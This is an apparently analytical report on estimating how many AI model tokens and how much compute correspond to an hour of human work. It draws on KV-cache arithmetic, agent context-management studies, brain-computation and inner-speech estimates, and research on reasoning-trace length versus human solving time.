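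Providers can recover some of the lost time with speculative decoding. A small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, so one reading of memory can yield more than one token. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Erdil found that generation speed rises roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth, because faster memory doesn't remove the fixed delays in communication between chips. Eight times the bandwidth would therefore only about double the speed.

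Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs, because the theory alone predicted speeds about five times too high on average. It then estimated that, at the end of 2025, the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if prompts were 8,000 tokens long, 6 billion if they were 25,000 and 500 million if they were 128,000. A forecaster estimating how many AI researchers those chips could run could therefore be too high by a factor of 40 if they assumed 8,000-token prompts for agents that use 128,000-token ones. The real gap is probably smaller, because Epoch AI treated every request as new, so each 1,000 tokens of output required processing a full 128,000-token prompt. In the median step that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the model took 119,000 tokens from the cache and processed only 875 new ones.

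### The size of the KV cache

In a conventional model, the size of the KV cache is:

bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens

The 2 is for keys and values. A layer is one of the model's successive stages of processing. Each layer stores several sets of keys and values, called KV heads, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. DeepSeek-V1, an early open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 95 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, and stores each number in 2 bytes. That makes 389,120 bytes per token, or about 39 GB for 100,000 tokens. (The calculation is only an illustration, since the model couldn't handle texts of that length.)

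| Model | Bytes per token | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V1 | 389,120 | 39 GB | 389 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35,000 | 3.5 GB | 35 GB (above its limit of 256,000 tokens) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 89 MB | 0.89 GB |

Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed version of the keys and values. DeepSeek's newer models also reduce the number of entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers that merge the entries for each small group of tokens into one, then use a quick scoring step to pick the most relevant merged entries for each new token. Other layers merge much larger groups and use all the merged entries. The latest tokens stay uncompressed in a small separate store. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes saving more memory by sharing entries between layers and storing most numbers in about 4 bits. A GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of fast memory. Ignoring the space the model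 takes up, it could hold 34 caches of a million tokens each with the DeepSeek-V1 design, or 15,000 with the newest.

These designs also make the rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter more accurate for long texts. DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs only a quarter more computation per generated token as the text grows from 4,000 to 1 million tokens. The model also uses 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, so an estimate of its FLOP has to count new input and output separately. DeepSeek reports that the model matches leading closed models on standard agent tests but trails much larger models on science-oriented ones. Low compute per token may therefore come with a lower success rate in research.

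### Keeping a months-long project in memory

Months of work produce more text than a model can hold. Suppose a project takes 5,000 steps of 2,000 tokens each. That adds up to 10 million tokens, but leading models accept only about a million at once, so the agent has to restart regularly with a shorter record. The table applies the rereading formula to this project at Opus 5.5 prices. Every total includes $40 for new input and $40 for output.

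| Steps between restarts | Longest record | Tokens reread | Cost of rereading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (not possible today) | 10 million | 25 billion | $5,000 | $5,080 |
| 200 | 400,000 | 995 million | $199 | $279 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 245 million | $49 | $129 |
| 20 | 40,000 | 95 million | $19 | $99 |

Carrying a 5,000-token summary through all 5,000 steps would add only about $5, so restarts remove most of the cost of a long project. Very frequent restarts save little more. But each restart loses information, which lowers the success rate p.

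Keeping the full record avoids that loss while the record fits in the context window, though models are worse at using relevant information in a very long text. The usual alternative is to have a model summarise the record when it gets too long. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is already common. Sessions that needed such shortening accounted for 44% of the tokens in a trace of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions, and the median shortening removed 73% of the text.

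Satish and colleagues tested ways of shortening the record in nearly 35,000 runs, with three small open models on two sets of coding tasks. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified:

| Method | Issues solved | Input bill relative to full record |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 53.0% | 1.00 |
| Delete old tool results | 53.7% | 0.71 |
| Delete the oldest messages | 44.3% | 0.87 |
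| Summarise everything | 42.0% | 0.93 |

Deleting old tool results and summarising everything each cut token use by about 40%, but they had very different effects on the bill. Rewriting the record breaks the match with the cached text, so the provider charges full price for more of the input. The cost per accepted result, which is the bill divided by the success rate, fell by about 30% with deletion and rose by about 17% with summarising.

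The best method varied with the model and the tasks. On the second set, which involved varied work at a command line, 11 of the 12 methods cut Qwen's success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points. The harness typically shortened records at a threshold of 15,000 tokens, far below what a long project would allow. Waiting longer tended to help. In a smaller test of summaries, raising the threshold from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens increased the success rate from 51% to 63%. The losses may therefore be smaller when a leading model summarises a record of several hundred thousand tokens. But a months-long project would need many more summaries, and each could omit something important.

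External notes avoid some of this by keeping the details in files that the agent opens when it needs them. Reading a 5,000-token notes file at the start of 100 sessions would cost about $2. Retrieval can cost more, judging by Park and colleagues' tests of agents answering questions from a large collection of documents. Searches made up 57% to 89% of the steps and 22% to 50% of the cost. Agents made 3 to 6 searches per run when files with descriptive names were in one folder, but 7 to 16 when files with random names were in nested folders. Also, 42% of their folder listings duplicated one from another session. The greater risk for research is that an agent doesn't look up something it has forgotten. If the notes leave out a failed experiment, the agent may run it again.

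Park and colleagues found that agents later referred to only 27% of the text in tool results, on average, so storing material outside the record makes sense. A harness could keep the full result in a file and show the model an extract, though the model might have to make another call if the extract omits something it needs.

With subagents, a main agent gives each part of the work to another agent with a fresh record and receives only a short report. If ten subagents took 20 steps each and needed nothing from one another, they would read 4.2 million tokens in total, compared with 40.2 million in the 200-step run. Real subtasks depend on each other, which reduces the saving. Park and colleagues replayed recorded runs as if each subtask had carried only the earlier steps it depended on, using a model to judge the dependencies. This cut input tokens by 8% in the shortest runs and 33% in the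 longest. A real system would also use tokens on the instructions and reports, and on any files that several subagents had to read. The main agent sees only the reports, so it can miss an odd result that a subagent left out as minor.

### What a reported token count must state

A token count is usable in a conversion factor only if the report of it states:

- new input, cache writes, cached input and output separately, and whether output includes reasoning. Labels differ between providers. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Code's "input tokens" exclude cached text, while Codex's input total includes it.
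- the model, its reasoning setting, the harness and the date of the prices. Park and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex could cost twice as much as a bare harness with similar accuracy.
- the number of steps, the longest record, and how the harness shortened it.
- whether the count includes subagents, calls that wrote summaries, and failed or abandoned attempts.
- how many times the agent ran each task, with the average and the spread.
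- the check that results had to pass, and the share that passed.
- the human-hours of the task, and who measured or estimated them.

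## Estimates from brain computation and from the speed of thought

The token count in a conversion factor has to come from real runs, and nobody has published any for most kinds of scientific work, so forecasters have based estimates on people instead. Some start from the amount of computation that would be enough to do what a brain does, and others from how fast a person thinks in words. Both methods give an estimate for any hour of work in any field without running an agent or a test, but their central estimates differ from each other by a factor of 200 to 1,200.

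### Carlsmith's estimate for the brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He wrote the report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted it to help forecast when advanced AI would arrive. His background is in philosophy, and he consulted more than 30 experts.

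The report estimates how much computation is sufficient, which may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge with only one old bridge to study. Counting its bricks might show that 100,000 are enough, but not whether fewer would also be enough.

He gives most weight to an estimate built up from the brain's cells. Neurons signal to each other with electrical pulses called spikes, which cross from one cell to the next at junctions called synapses. The computation needed to imitate this is:

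FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron spikes between once every ten seconds and once a second. So between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second. A simple model of what one spike does to the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. This gives an estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

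Carlsmith also allows 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron for computing when it spikes, which over 10^11 neurons again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A million FLOP/s would be enough to run a detailed set of equations describing the cell's electrical behaviour, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessary. He guesses that learning fits within the same range, and that chemical and other signals add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise. His spiking rates are lower than those in many earlier estimates. Assuming an average of ten spikes a second instead would raise the synapse part of the estimate at least tenfold.

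Carlsmith checked the range against several cruder methods. One starts with the compute needed to roughly do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. For example, an image-recognition network uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, which makes 10^10 FLOP/s. If fully matching people would take 100 times as much, and the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, the whole brain comes to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the factor of 100 and the 1% of the visual cortex "very made-up".

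| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Neurons and synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, from neural networks that predict its output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Communication within the brain, compared with one 2017 chip | up to 10^14 |
| Communication within the brain, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
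| Physical limit for a computer running on the brain's 20 watts | 7 × 10^21 |

The last row is much higher than the others because it is the upper limit on what an ideal computer could do with the brain's energy supply. It isn't a strict upper limit on the FLOP needed to match the brain, since the brain may not work by anything like floating-point operations.

The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is the middle of the report's main range on a logarithmic scale, and about the median of Carlsmith's guesses for one specific type of brain model. It isn't the result of any multiplication in the report. He also finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones. On this basis, he judges it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. These probabilities are his own considered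 judgments, and he warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

At 10^15 FLOP/s, an hour takes 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. If a model uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token (Epoch AI's range for GPT-5), that is enough for 6 to 36 million tokens. The full range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 60,000 to 3.6 billion tokens.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses about 32 billion FLOP for each output token, so the same brain-hour converts to over 110 million of its tokens. By this method, a model that uses less compute per token would need more tokens to match a person, which makes no sense as a forecast of what it would use on a task. The brain figure is an estimate of FLOP, so a token count derived from it mostly reflects the model's size.

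### How fast people think in words

The rate of 380 words a minute behind Epoch AI's 30,000 tokens an hour also appears in Steinhardt's (2023) forecast *What will GPT-2030 look like?* Steinhardt took it from a psychology experiment that he dates to 2016, but the experiment is from *The Rate of Inner Speech* (Korba, 1990). Korba had people solve verbal problems silently while he recorded faint activity in their speech muscles. For each problem, they reported the words that had gone through their heads, then expanded them into a full statement of their reasoning. A person might think "even, so no" where the full statement would be "the sum has to be even, so 17 can't be the answer".

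According to Steinhardt, the clipped version ran at 380 words a minute and the full version at about 4,200. He chose 380 because it is close to ordinary reading and listening speeds. This is a weak reason, because those speeds measure how fast people take in someone else's text rather than how fast they think.

| Activity | Words a minute | Tokens an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Typing (advanced typist) | 120 | 9,600 |
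| Speaking | 160 | 12,800 |
| Reading | 300 | 24,000 |
| Inner speech, as reported | 380 | 30,400 |
| Listening to speeded-up speech | 400 | 32,000 |
| Inner speech, written out in full | 4,200 | 336,000 |

The choice between the two versions of inner speech changes the estimate elevenfold. A model's reasoning trace usually consists of fairly complete sentences, so the full version may be the better match. But it is less reliable, because people produced the extra words afterwards, when explaining themselves, and may have added reasoning they hadn't done at the time.

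Self-reports of inner speech are doubtful. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, also found that people produce full sentences faster in their heads than aloud, but concluded that self-timed rates need checking against physical measurements. The conversion to tokens is a smaller problem. Steinhardt suspects that two tokens per word may be more realistic than four tokens for every three words, which would raise the estimate from 30,000 tokens to about 46,000.

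### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured human speed in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Their example is an advanced typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about 1 bit of information, and the typist works at about 10 bits a second.

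Zheng and Meister found similar rates in very different activities. Competitors in blindfolded Rubik's cube solving take in about 12 bits a second while memorising the cube. Professional StarCraft players manage about 10 bits a second, and a champion memorising binary digits about 5. The rate for reading is 28 to 45. They list 13 for listening to English and 39 for speech, but listeners can keep up with speech, so the gap must come largely from how the underlying studies counted bits.

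A token is about four characters and carries roughly 4 bits, so 10 bits a second is 2.5 tokens a second, or 9,000 an hour. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the rate measures how quickly a person settles which outcome a task will have, so 9,000 shouldn't be treated as the number of tokens needed for an hour's thought. The rate counts which key a person presses, but not how hard they press it or any thinking that leaves the outcome unchanged. A mathematician who thinks for an hour and then writes down a 300-character lemma has produced about 300 bits, which is 30 seconds' work at 10 bits a second.

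### Epoch AI's count of digital workers

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, Epoch AI, 2025) counts digital workers by dividing the tokens that OpenAI's chips can produce in a day by the tokens needed to match one person's working day.

Epoch AI estimated the daily supply of tokens in two ways. The first used press reports to estimate that OpenAI's chips for running models were equivalent to 480,000 Nvidia H100s, which could do about 10^25 FLOP a day at realistic efficiency. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI rounds to 10 to 100 trillion. The second multiplied four billion ChatGPT messages a day by 4,000 tokens each to get 16 trillion tokens, and business customers might add a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

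As a check, Epoch AI compared this with 35 trillion tokens a day from Google's models. It describes Google's tokens as "generated" in the text and "processed" in a note. If Google's total includes input, the comparison is weak, because agents can read hundreds of tokens for every one they write.

For the human side, Epoch AI assumed an eight-hour day:

| Basis | Tokens per working day | Digital workers |
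|---|---|---|
| 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5 on software tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5 on software tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| Epoch AI's combined estimate | | 7 million (90% interval 400,000 to about 300 million) |

The combined median is almost the same as the 7.6 million from the software figures alone, which is the midpoint of 2.4 and 24 million on a logarithmic scale. Giving the speed-of-thought estimate equal weight would have produced about 24 million, so that estimate seems to have mainly widened the interval, with little effect on the median. By coincidence, the 336,000 tokens an hour in Korba's full version of inner speech would also mean 7 million workers.

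Epoch AI makes a slip in its comparison with the brain. It divides 10^25 FLOP a day by a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s, gets around 100,000 workers, and calls this about 500 times smaller than its own estimate. But that estimate is 7 million, which is only 70 times as large. The summary of Denain and colleagues mentions "tens of millions" of workers, and 50 million would be 500 times 100,000, so the comparison may be left over from an earlier version of the estimate.

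The brain count is also based on a 24-hour workday, whereas the token counts are based on eight hours. Chips that run all day can cover three eight-hour shifts. With an eight-hour workday, each brain needs 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP per day, and the same chips support about 350,000 workers. The gap is then a factor of 20 rather than 500.

Even that gap is well within the uncertainty of the brain estimate. With Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the chips would support anywhere from 35 million workers down to 3,500. A value of 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s would give exactly Epoch AI's 7 million. The two methods are therefore consistent, but the brain-based range is so wide that agreement with it means little.

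### The estimates side by side

This table puts all the estimates in the same units, assuming 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. It converts the brain estimate from FLOP to tokens, and every other estimate from tokens to FLOP.

| Basis | Tokens per hour | FLOP per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits a second | 9,000 | 9 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 |
| Inner speech, as reported | 30,000 | 3 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^16 |
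| Inner speech, written out in full | 336,000 | 3 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^17 |
| 7 million digital workers | 340,000 | 3 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^17 |
| GPT-5 on software tasks | 100,000 to 1 million | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | 60,000 to 360,000 | 3.6 × 10^16 |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 6 million to 36 million | 3.6 × 10^18 |
| Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s | 600 million to 3.6 billion | 3.6 × 10^20 |

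Only the GPT-5 row comes from an AI system doing tasks. Its range is above the usual speed-of-thought figure and overlaps only the bottom of the brain range. The central brain estimate is 6 to 360 times the GPT-5 estimate in FLOP.

### Why the figures differ

One explanation is that much of the brain serves perception and movement, which a researcher working at a desk hardly needs. If nine-tenths of the brain's computation goes to seeing, moving and keeping the body running, that leaves 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP an hour, or 600,000 to 3.6 million tokens. This overlaps with the GPT-5 range but is still 20 to 120 times the figure from inner speech. Thinking would have to use less than 1% of the brain's computation to match the inner-speech figure.

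Zheng and Meister give some reasons to take such a small share seriously. A published model of simple decision-making in monkeys needs only 2,000 simulated neurons. A fruit fly steers, feeds and courts with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in planning, has as many as 5,000 flies. But Zheng and Meister find it puzzling that the slow, deliberate part of the brain has so many neurons. They know of no convincing explanation, and it would be rash to assume that the extra neurons do nothing. Scientists also use their visual system to think, such as when they picture a molecule or look for a pattern in a graph. Carlsmith adds that neuroscientists are now less inclined to see each region of the cortex as specialised for one kind of task.

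Unspoken thought may account for more of the gap. People don't do all their thinking in words, and some adults can reason despite reporting almost no inner speech. Counting inner words would put an hour of their thinking at close to zero tokens. The 30,000 figure is therefore probably too low as a measure of mental work, though nobody knows by how much. The bit rates show that non-verbal tasks such as StarCraft produce outcomes no faster than typing does, but they don't measure how much computation went into each outcome.

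How much work a token represents is also uncertain. Steinhardt points out that language models produce text that people would write slowly, such as code or arguments with references, so one of a model's words can represent more work than a word of inner speech. But models are also wordy. They differ widely in how many tokens they use on the same software issue, so there is no reason to expect a person's count of inner words to match any model's token count. Comparing the length of a model's trace with the time people take to solve the same problems is a much better test than comparing words per minute.

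The most important explanation is that the brain figure describes a different quantity from the compute a task requires. At GPT-5's assumed size, an agent that writes 100 tokens a second continuously does 1 to 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so it would take 17 to 100 such agents writing at once to reach 10^15. When GPT-5 completes an hour-long software task with less than 10^15 FLOP/s, the task clearly doesn't require that much, which is consistent with Carlsmith's wording. Epoch AI blurs this distinction when it writes that the brain "needs" 10^15 FLOP/s to run.

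The comparison is also uneven because a brain can do every task that people can do and learn new ones, while GPT-5 did only some of the tasks in a set of software problems. A system that could do a researcher's whole job might need more computation per hour than GPT-5 used, even for the easy parts.

### Objections to brain-based estimates

The most common objection to using the brain in AI forecasts is that hardware is useless without software. Carlsmith cites the writer Jaron Lanier and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those who raise it, and he agrees. He assumes the right software in his estimate and doesn't say when anyone will write it. In machine learning, creating the software means training, which can take vastly more compute than running the result. One image-recognition network in his report takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took 10^19 to train. The need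 for software matters a great deal for predicting when AI will match a scientist, but less for a conversion factor, which covers only the compute needed to run a system that already works.

Other critics think that the brain is too intricate or too efficient for any digital computer to imitate at a reasonable cost. Their strongest evidence is a detailed neural network model of a single neuron's behavior, which could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. At that rate, all of OpenAI's chips in Epoch AI's calculation would support less than one worker. Carlsmith answers that matching the brain's performance doesn't require copying every detail of its cells. If the neuron model uses more compute than necessary, it is a poor guide to how much compute the neuron's job requires.

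The opposite criticism is that brain-based estimates may be too high, and it seems stronger now that AI systems do some research tasks. The brain had to be made of living cells, fit in a skull and run on food, and evolution couldn't start again with a better design. Copying such a system could take far more computation than solving the same problems directly. Carlsmith notes that counting low-level events also gives misleading results for ordinary computers. Counting every switching transistor in a chip as an operation would greatly overstate how much arithmetic the chip can do.

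Estimates in FLOP/s also leave out memory, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Zheng and Meister calculate that recording the strength of every synapse would take about 50 TB, nearly four times the fast memory of a GB200 rack. They also calculate that a person can take in at most about 4 GB of information in a hundred years, and that the genome adds less than 1 GB. So the memory needed to match a brain might be anywhere from a few GB to 50 TB.

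### What the estimates can be used for

The brain estimate is most useful for questions that extend beyond today's models, such as whether existing chips could in principle support a large artificial workforce. Even at 10^17 FLOP/s, near the pessimistic end, OpenAI's chips in 2025 had enough raw computation to match about 3,500 people working eight-hour days. The estimate is nearly useless for setting a budget. At the efficiency Epoch AI assumed, matching an hour of brain computation at 10^15 FLOP/s would occupy an H100 for about four hours, which costs about $8 at $2 per chip-hour. Across Carlsmith's range, the cost of that hour runs from 8 cents to over $800.

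The inner-speech estimate of 30,000 tokens is not a sound basis for counting workers or setting prices, because it multiplies a self-reported rate by the assumption that one token can replace three-quarters of a word of thought, and no experiment supports that assumption. The estimate is mainly useful as a warning, since anyone who claims that a model replaces an hour of research with 30,000 tokens probably got the number from this calculation and not from any task.

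Reading speed limits how fast people can check an AI's work. At 300 words a minute, a person reads about 24,000 tokens an hour. GPT-5 wrote 100,000 to a million tokens during an hour-long software task, which would take between 4 and 42 hours to read. A supervisor who wants to spend less time checking the work than the task would have taken has to rely on a summary, a test or a small sample of the trace.

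## Reasoning length and human solving time on science and mathematics problems

When people and models attempt the same problems, researchers can compare human minutes with model tokens without guessing how many words a person thinks. Models write longer reasoning traces on problems that take people longer, but the number of tokens per human minute can differ more than a hundredfold across models and problems.

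### Seven kinds of problem

The main study is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, PNAS, 2025). According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's processing time depends more on its hardware than on how much reasoning it does.

Two later papers reused much of the data: Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, and Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*. They give these numbers for the human side:

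| Kind of problem | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in digits and in words | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relations (A is taller than B, B is taller than C) | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive judgements about short scenarios | 144 | 58 |
| ARC puzzles | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

There are seven kinds, counting the two forms of arithmetic separately. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and applies it to a new grid.

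The main model was DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025. The correlation between its trace length and human solving time averaged 0.57 within each of the seven kinds of problem, and was 0.97 when comparing the averages for each kind. Arithmetic took both people and the model the least effort, and ARC took the most.

The correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only seven points, with arithmetic and ARC far apart at the two ends. Hu and Wang left out ARC, used two open models from OpenAI (gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b), and got about 0.89 from six points. The correlation of 0.57 is more useful for predicting how many tokens a particular problem will take, but it explains only about a third of the variation. On ARC alone, Wang found rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 for five models.

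### What the critics dispute

Three critical letters followed in the same journal, and Hu and Wang summarise the exchange. Dujmović compared people and models to birds and cars, arguing that similar behaviour doesn't establish a similar mechanism. In a letter that preceded his paper with Wang, Hu argued that the reasoning trace may help the model produce its next words without recording the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing a regular relationship between reasoning length and human solving time, which doesn't require a shared mechanism or a trace that faithfully records the computation. These two objections hardly affect a conversion factor, since a user pays for the tokens whatever they represent.

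The third objection is more relevant. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of gpt-oss-120b's traces on six of the seven kinds of problem, and in one condition removed the trace. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The model also used about as many tokens to add two-digit numbers as to add one-digit numbers, although people took longer over the two-digit ones. If a model answers just as well without a trace, the trace's length reflects how the model tends to write rather than what the problem requires.

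De Varda and colleagues answered that traces are linked to accuracy and reflect several aspects of a problem's complexity. They attributed the long traces on trivial sums to a minimum length that the model writes even for easy questions. Both sides may be partly right. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found that more reasoning effort improved accuracy on the hardest third of his problems. A forecaster can therefore expect many of the tokens on easy problems to be optional, and fewer of those on hard problems.

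Vankov and colleagues suggest that the correlation arises because training data pairs harder problems with longer worked solutions, which models then imitate. But copying long solutions evidently isn't enough to produce the full effect. Hu and Wang cite an earlier experiment in which smaller models learned by imitating a reasoning model's traces. Their correlation with human times averaged 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the original models, which had learned through rewards for correct answers.

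### Reasoning effort

Hu and Wang ran the two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort settings, and found almost the same correlation between reasoning length and human solving time at all three. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more tokens for the harder version of an arithmetic problem, such as one with three numbers to add instead of two.

The evidence that the effort setting makes no difference is weaker than it appears. Hu and Wang note that the test would be uninformative if the setting didn't change the length of the reasoning traces, and on arithmetic it hardly did. Their statistical tests favoured "no difference" by only about 2.4 to 1, which they call inconclusive.

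The setting has a far larger effect on other models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, a study of how the presentation of options affects AI agents' choices, estimated that GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort, and over 100 times as much at medium effort, as it did at minimal effort. The setting can therefore change the conversion factor by two orders of magnitude, even if it leaves the ranking of problems unchanged.

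### A test that controls for reading time

Longer questions take people longer to read and may also prompt models to write more, so solving time and reasoning length could correlate even if people and models don't find the same problems hard to think through. Arthur controlled for this in a study of abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. Each of 120 people read 40 pairs of observations and chose between two explanations for each pair. One pair began with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ended with "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The better explanation was that his phone had rung during a performance.

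Question length correlated with human time at 0.67, so the analysis had to control for it. With question length held constant, the correlation between tokens and human time ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. Because the form of these questions doesn't indicate their difficulty, the result is harder to explain as a learned habit of writing more when a problem looks hard. But DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, also had a correlation of 0.20, and the gap between it and DeepSeek-R1 was small enough to be due to chance.

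Single runs understate the correlation between reasoning length and human solving time because reasoning length varies from run to run. Averaging 25 runs of gpt-oss-20b, sampled with some randomness, raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55.

Arthur's participants took 9.2 minutes on average for the whole session, or at most 14 seconds per question. The questions averaged 33.5 words, which take nearly 7 seconds to read at 300 words a minute, so about half of the human time was reading. A model processes the question as input tokens, so dividing its output tokens by the total human time gives roughly half as many tokens per minute as dividing by the time people spent thinking.

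### Longer traces on wrong answers

Wang examined separately which problems take longer and how long each attempt lasts before it succeeds or fails. A correlation combines the two. On the same ARC puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts had traces about 26% longer than their successful ones. The intuitive problems showed a similar pattern, though the human difference could be due to chance. On the relational problems, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed each group separately, but each model made only five to eight errors.

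One explanation is that people give up when they stop expecting progress, while models keep writing. The human records partly support this. People typically made 16 changes to the grid in the fastest quarter of failed ARC attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter, so some gave up early while others worked hard before failing. The models' failed traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually". But each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle.

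Other studies also found that models tend to take less time or fewer steps when they answer correctly. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds on the surgery questions it answered correctly and 2.5 seconds on those it got wrong. *How AI agents search* found that search agents mostly took fewer steps when they reached the right answer, though the effect was small. Neither comparison separates the effect of persistence from that of difficulty, since harder questions both take longer and cause more errors.

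A conversion factor should reflect the full difference in length between wrong and right traces, including the part due to harder problems. Without holding the puzzle constant, the models' wrong ARC traces were about 2.2 times as long as their right ones. DeepSeek-R1 got 237 of its 298 scored puzzles wrong, or nearly four for each one it solved. If its wrong traces were longer by the same ratio, each accepted answer took about 9.5 times as many tokens as a successful trace. Dividing the length of a successful trace by the success rate would give a factor of only 4.9.

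### Why a correlation doesn't give a rate

Three invented models show the problem. Each produces a perfect correlation when the human times and token counts are on logarithmic scales, as they are in these studies:

| Human time | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 100 tokens |
| 1 minute | 600 tokens | 6,000 tokens | 245 tokens |
| 6 minutes | 3,600 tokens | 36,000 tokens | 600 tokens |
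| Tokens per minute | 600 | 6,000 | 600, then 245, then 100 |

Model B uses ten times as many tokens as model A on every problem, but this difference does not affect the correlation. Model C's tokens grow with the square root of human time, so it uses fewer tokens per minute of human time as problems get longer. Applying its one-minute rate to an hour-long problem would predict 14,700 tokens, but the pattern in the table gives about 1,900. A forecaster needs the level and slope of the relationship as well as the correlation.

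Even a reliable rate for single problems may not hold for a series of them. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports a test of ten reasoning models on 250 pairs of mathematics problems, with each pair combined into one question. If the two problems are independent, the tokens used for the pair should equal the sum of the tokens used for each problem alone. None of the ten models met this condition. The human-hours for a project are usually the sum of the hours for its steps, and these results give no reason to assume that tokens add up in the same way.

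### Tokens per human minute

Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports how many tokens 2025 models used on simple factual questions, logic puzzles and problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. One AIME problem gives the total number of apples on six trees and the pattern they follow, and asks for the largest number on any one tree. DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens on it and gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. AIME allows three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, but this problem was the first and probably one of the easiest, so the table also includes a time of two minutes.

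| Question | Human time | gpt-oss-120b, tokens per minute | DeepSeek-R1-0528, tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which continent is Brazil on? | 3 seconds (assumed) | 320 | 3,100 |
| AIME apple problem | 12 minutes (contest average) | 22 | 260 |
| AIME apple problem | 2 minutes (assumed) | 130 | 1,600 |

The first row uses the traces Nous Research printed, which are about 16 and 156 tokens long at three-quarters of a word per token. The extra tokens in DeepSeek-R1-0528's trace are a double-check of the answer and speculation about whether the question was for a school assignment.

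The number of tokens that match a minute of human work depends heavily on the person. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, sees the host open a losing door, and must decide whether to switch. gpt-oss-120b recognised the problem and wrote about 36 tokens. Someone who also knows the answer might take 20 seconds, which gives 108 tokens per minute of human time, while the rate is about 7 for someone who works it out in five minutes.

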